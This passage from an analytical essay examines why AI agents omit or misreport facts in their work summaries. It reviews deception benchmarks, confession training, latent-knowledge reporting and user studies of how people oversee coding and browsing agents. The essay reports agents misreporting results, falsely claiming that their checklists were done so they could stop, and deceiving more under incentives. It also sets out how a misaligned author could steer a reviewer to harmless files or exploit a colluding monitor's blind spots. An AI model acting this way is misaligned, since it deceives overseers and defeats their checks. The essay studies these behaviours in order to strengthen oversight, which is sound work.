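The third explanation is that a model leaves out a fact because it represents that fact as damaging to some aim of its own. The field studies contain no clear evidence of this. When Greenblatt asked agents whether they had followed all their instructions, they typically admitted that they hadn't. An agent trying to hide the failure would have had a strong reason to claim that it had followed them.

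That evidence is limited because models have few occasions to omit things strategically in ordinary coding sessions. Even a hundred honest admissions about unfinished tests are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had detected a security hole and keeping it served the model's goals.

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' reports change when misleading people becomes more useful. They built 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. The tasks in each pair had the same facts, tools and requirements, but one added a pressure, an incentive, a chance to escape notice, or a conflict between goals. The agent had access to the relevant facts. For example, a tool's output might show that a file didn't exist, and the researchers would check whether the agent claimed to have downloaded it.

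Averaged across nine models, these additions increased the rate of deception in every kind of task:

| Kind of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

This is evidence that ordinary compression isn't the whole explanation, since the facts stayed the same and only the reasons to misreport them changed. In the tasks that used tools, incentives produced the highest rate of deception in eight of the nine models. These results don't show that the models have hidden aims, because a model that has learned to look successful would also respond to an incentive to do so. Some tasks also came close to asking for concealment, such as one in which the agent's department required it to preserve an earlier conclusion. An agent that complied may simply have been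 too obedient.

The results for neutral long tasks, where nothing had been added to encourage deception, are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5, an AI model, rated Claude Opus 5 as deceptive in 58% of them, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher rate might reflect a habit of overstating success, but it might also include cases in which the agent failed to account for a new fact, since the tasks deliberately changed facts along the way. Claude Fable 5 agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases, and most of the disagreements concerned implicit concealment, the behavior that matters most here.

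In one experiment, as the number of inducements to deceive rose from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% to 19% and its refusal rate rose from 24% to 57%. Xu and colleagues suggest that several inducements make a request look suspicious, while a single one looks like an ordinary work goal. A company that tests its agents only with obvious temptations might therefore underestimate how often they deceive.

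### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A report could read the same under all three explanations, so researchers would have to change the circumstances and see whether the omission disappears.

| Change | Ordinary compression | Reward for apparent success | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a longer report | More of the missing facts appear | More successes appear, but problems often stay missing | The damaging fact stays missing |
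| Ask about the missing fact | The agent answers if it still has the information | The agent usually admits the problem | The agent may deny it or claim not to know |
| Make finding problems the task | The agent reports what it finds | The agent reports the problem readily, because doing so now counts as success | The agent still leaves out the damaging fact |

The last change is the most useful for separating the second and third explanations. Suppose researchers plant a leak in a codebase, then ask one copy of a model to prepare the code for release and another to search it for leaks. A merely optimized model may omit the leak from the release page but should report it in the search. A model that has the goal of keeping the leak in place has a reason to omit it both times. To rule out inability, the researchers would also need to show that the model can find the leak when hiding it wouldn't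 serve that goal.

Even this test could fail, because a model with a hidden aim might recognize it and report the leak to appear trustworthy. A model might also miss the leak just because one search went badly, so researchers would have to repeat the test many times. They could also compare reports from models trained with different rewards. If overstatement fell when developers stopped rewarding apparent success, that would directly support the second explanation.

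When a model's behavior is ambiguous, its internal activity might provide useful evidence. Wen and colleagues tried probes, which are small classifiers that read this activity. Probes had worked on models that researchers had deliberately trained to mislead, but they did not reliably detect errors that ordinary training had made more persuasive. A tool that detects misleading text with one cause may therefore miss misleading text with another.

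### Rewarding models for confessing

If training has taught models to look successful, different training might teach them to admit failure. In December 2025, OpenAI published a training method for this, called confessions. After the model answers a request, it receives a second one, to report whether its answer complied with its instructions. In this confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties.

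A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating. OpenAI's researchers expected models to learn to confess honestly as long as admitting a violation was easier than inventing a convincing cover story.

One of Greenblatt's attempts to control his agents shows why this separation matters. He used software that stopped an agent from finishing until it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task and its checklist. Agents sometimes made this statement when it was plainly false, and it let them stop. A confession has no such effect on the original task.

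OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke violations such as inventing facts, disobeying instructions and gaming tests. When the model misbehaved, it often confessed, even if its original answer had hidden the problem. On average across these tasks, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI presented the work as a proof of concept, and the training made confessions only modestly more honest.

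The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show how often a model confesses when it has broken its instructions. If the model broke them in half of the cases, it would have confessed to about 91% of its violations, but if it broke them in only a tenth, it would have confessed to 56%. The figure is still encouraging as a measure of how many hidden problems remained in these tests.

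Confessions also leave out what the model doesn't recognize as a problem. An agent that never connected the cache with the nightly sync would have nothing to confess about customer records. Someone also has to pass the confession up through the layers, and if the author of the next summary drops it, the manager never sees it.

### Reporting what a person would believe

A deeper objection comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera, but a thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal predictions might distinguish the real diamond from the picture, even though the video would look the same to them.

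The developers want to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions about what the system knows. They collect cases where people are sure of the answer and reward the reporter for getting those right. One possible reporter translates the system's knowledge directly into answers. Another works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people judge the situation correctly, so the training can't distinguish them. If a thief puts up the picture, the first reporter says the diamond is gone, and the second says it is safe.

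Errors in the training data make this worse. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts during confession training, and the grader can recognize only 900 of them. If the model confesses to all 1,000, a grader that trusts its own judgment would mark 100 of those confessions wrong. The model would get a perfect score by confessing only to the 900, so the reward would favor hiding the other 100.

Confessions are easier to check because the model can point to its evidence. If it names the file that sends out customers' email addresses, the grader can open that file and confirm the leak, even if the grader would never have found it alone. In the example, a grader that checked every confession could confirm the other 100 shortcuts, and the fully honest model would no longer lose points. The model that left them out wouldn't lose points either, because the grader still couldn't tell that anything was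 missing.

Developers could break this tie by planting violations that the grader can't see and rewarding models that confess to them. That would teach a model to report more than an ordinary grader would notice. But the model might learn to report only the violations it expects the developers to know about, rather than all of them. Both behaviors would produce the same report on every planted case and could differ on a violation that the developers had missed.

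In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano and his coauthors looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and described how the obvious ones could fail. They did not show that models will learn the second kind of reporting. OpenAI's results show that confessions can bring out violations that people already know how to recognize, but not whether the model would also confess to one that no grader could confirm. When an agent has reviewed all 10,000 files and confesses nothing, a grader can't easily tell an honest report from one that matches what its readers already believe.

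## Do human readers look beneath the summary?

Access to the source behind a summary protects readers only if someone opens it. Supporters of layered summaries can answer many objections by pointing out that the source is still there, so a manager who doubts the release page can check the files.

The possibility of a check might still help by changing what the author writes. Suppose a misaligned author gains $g$ if it hides a leak successfully and loses $L$ if the manager finds the leak, which happens with probability $p$. Hiding the leak pays on average only if

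$$(1-p)\,g>p\,L.$$

If the chance $p$ of catching an omission is one half, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter the author. If the manager opens 20 random files out of 10,000 and only one contains the leak, $p$ is at most 0.2%, and the penalty would have to be more than 499 times the gain. A penalty can't deter a limited author from omitting something it never noticed, and a merely optimized author will change only if the results of the checks affect its training.

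If readers are likely to open the right files, there is therefore good reason to trust layered summaries, even from an author whose honesty is in doubt. The less likely readers are to do so, the more a rival AI or an automatic check is needed to find problems. The user studies below help to estimate how often readers would find a problem, but they did not test whether AI authors respond to the risk of being caught.

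### How developers read agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards, and many took shortcuts: treating the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, accepting passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming the output for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. Relying on the plan is risky because, as the previous section described, when an agent departs from its plan, its report tends to make the work sound closer to the plan than it was.

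Some developers were much more careful, including one who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Most gave agents fairly small tasks, which made skimming safer than it would be for a release of 10,000 files. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work agents produce. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of surveyed software practitioners reviewed changes step by step, and people tended to loosen their oversight as they became more confident in the agent.

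In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention while planning the task but less once the agent began working. Two looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. They checked that the new spreadsheet looked right but paid little attention to the code. Immediately afterwards, without looking back at the script, none could say how many functions it contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

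Four people doing one task can't establish a general pattern. People can also check a spreadsheet without counting the functions in the script, but the spreadsheet would have looked the same if the script had also sent the data to another company.

### Confident readers who missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. The users checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realized only afterwards that they had, such as one who discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. A long exchange with an agent didn't always mean careful checking, since the user might only have been telling it to try again.

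The researchers then ran a controlled study in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and one with a visible failure that didn't pass them and had a comment explaining what was wrong. The order varied between participants. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent, and they could finish a task once the checks passed.

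In one task, the agent's code had to add up customers' charges. The silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a total of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They were usually confident when they missed one, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

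The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average, 39% here, might be quite different for other defects.

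Encountering a visible failure did not make participants better at catching silent defects overall. They caught 39% before their first visible failure and 40% afterwards. There may have been a brief effect, since they caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people. If the effect is real, readers will usually be less attentive when an author rarely makes visible mistakes.

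### Three reading failures

A reader can miss a defect by not opening the source, opening the wrong part of it, or misreading the evidence after finding it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what participants did in each task, so the 43 missed defects can be sorted roughly into these categories.

| What the participant did | Missed defects | Reading failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relied only on the automatic checks | 6 | Did not open the source |
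| Checked only in a general way | 23 | Did not open the source, or opened the wrong part |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 | Opened the wrong part |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 | Misread the evidence |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 | None |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its own code. Some participants in the first two rows may have read the code without the records showing it. Even so, in most of the missed cases the participant had done something beyond the required checks. A reminder to check might therefore not have helped much unless it also suggested what to look for.

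People can miss what matters even while they are watching an agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw AI agents that operated software through its screens. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Participants also focused on what the agent was doing, which made them less likely to notice manipulative designs in the software.

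### An interface that raised confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows users an action trace, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

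The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

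For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

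When participants recognized a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. These estimates are all uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

The checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers marked it by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete received a green check mark. A release page with similar marks could make the evidence easier to find but also encourage the manager to accept the author's interpretation of it.

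### Tested remedies for each failure

Asking people for approval more often is one way to make them open the source. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's actions at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred it. Those results don't show that people found more errors. Catalan and colleagues suggest interrupting users to make them think about the work, but did not test this with their four engineers.

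Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added links to help people open the right part. With the links, people recognized errors faster but did not find more of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison by Chen and colleagues of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

The most encouraging evidence on misreading comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who showed participants the results for their first three solutions after the first round. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do additional checks, but when their checks produced evidence of a defect, they recognized it in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Everyone received this feedback, so practice might explain the improvement.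 A company could test whether feedback helps by planting defects in practice releases and showing only some of its managers what they had missed.

Other suggestions still need tests with users. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking any claimed outcome, such as "all tests pass", that no action in the log verified. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing which requirements the automatic checks don't cover. Both changes would direct readers to gaps in the evidence rather than to a row of green check marks for what the agent says it has finished.

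### Twenty drill-downs into 10,000 files

Suppose the manager has time to open 20 of the 10,000 files, which would take about 50 minutes at the reading speed used earlier. One of the 10,000 contains the crash-report leak. If she opens it, assume she has an 86% chance of recognizing the leak, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* recognized the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence of it.

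If she chooses the files herself, she will probably follow the release page. If an honest author's page alerts her to the leak 41% of the time, as in the earlier example, and she then opens the right file, her overall chance of catching it is 0.41 × 0.86, or about 35%. A misaligned author can describe the new payments code as risky and cite 20 files that contain no problems. She may spend all her time on those files, confirm that the page describes them accurately, and approve the release with more confidence than before.

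If she picks 20 files at random, her chance of catching the leak is 0.17%, but the author can't influence which files she opens. A random sample is more useful for judging the author's general reliability. If one file summary in five left out something serious, 20 random files would almost certainly include at least one with such a summary.

A rival AI that has read the code can choose files for her. Suppose it finds the leak 45% of the time and includes the file among its 20 choices. Her chance of catching the leak is then 0.45 × 0.86, or about 39%. The true figure could be higher or lower. In Sun and colleagues' tests of real sessions, the best AI monitors cited at least some of the right evidence in 61% of cases, though they were told there was something to find.

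| Who chooses the 20 files | Honest author | Author hiding the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, following the page | 35% | About 0% |
| Random selection | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| An independent rival AI | 39% | 39% |

The rival's figure holds only if the author hasn't made the leak harder to find in the code and the rival ranks the suspect files well. If it gives her 100 files in no particular order and she opens 20, her chance drops to about 8%. If the rival is colluding with the author, she is no better off than when she followed the page.

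The rival has a larger advantage when the leak involves two files, as with the cache and the nightly sync. A random selection of 20 files would include both only about once in 263,000 tries. A manager following the page would have little reason to open both, but the rival can use two of the 20 drill-downs to show them to her together.

She could split the 20 files among three methods, taking ten from the rival's list, picking five at random, and using five to pursue her own questions, such as where customer data goes. If the rival usually ranks a real leak among its first ten suspicions, she loses little by checking only its top ten. The random files give her some information about the author's general reliability even if the rival is colluding, and her own questions might reveal something both AI systems overlooked.

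A good rival could also make the threat of a check more credible. If the manager has a 39% chance of catching a hidden leak, a penalty of about 1.6 times the author's gain is enough to make hiding it unprofitable. But if the rival is a copy of the same model as the author, the author may be able to predict which leaks the rival will miss and hide one of those instead.
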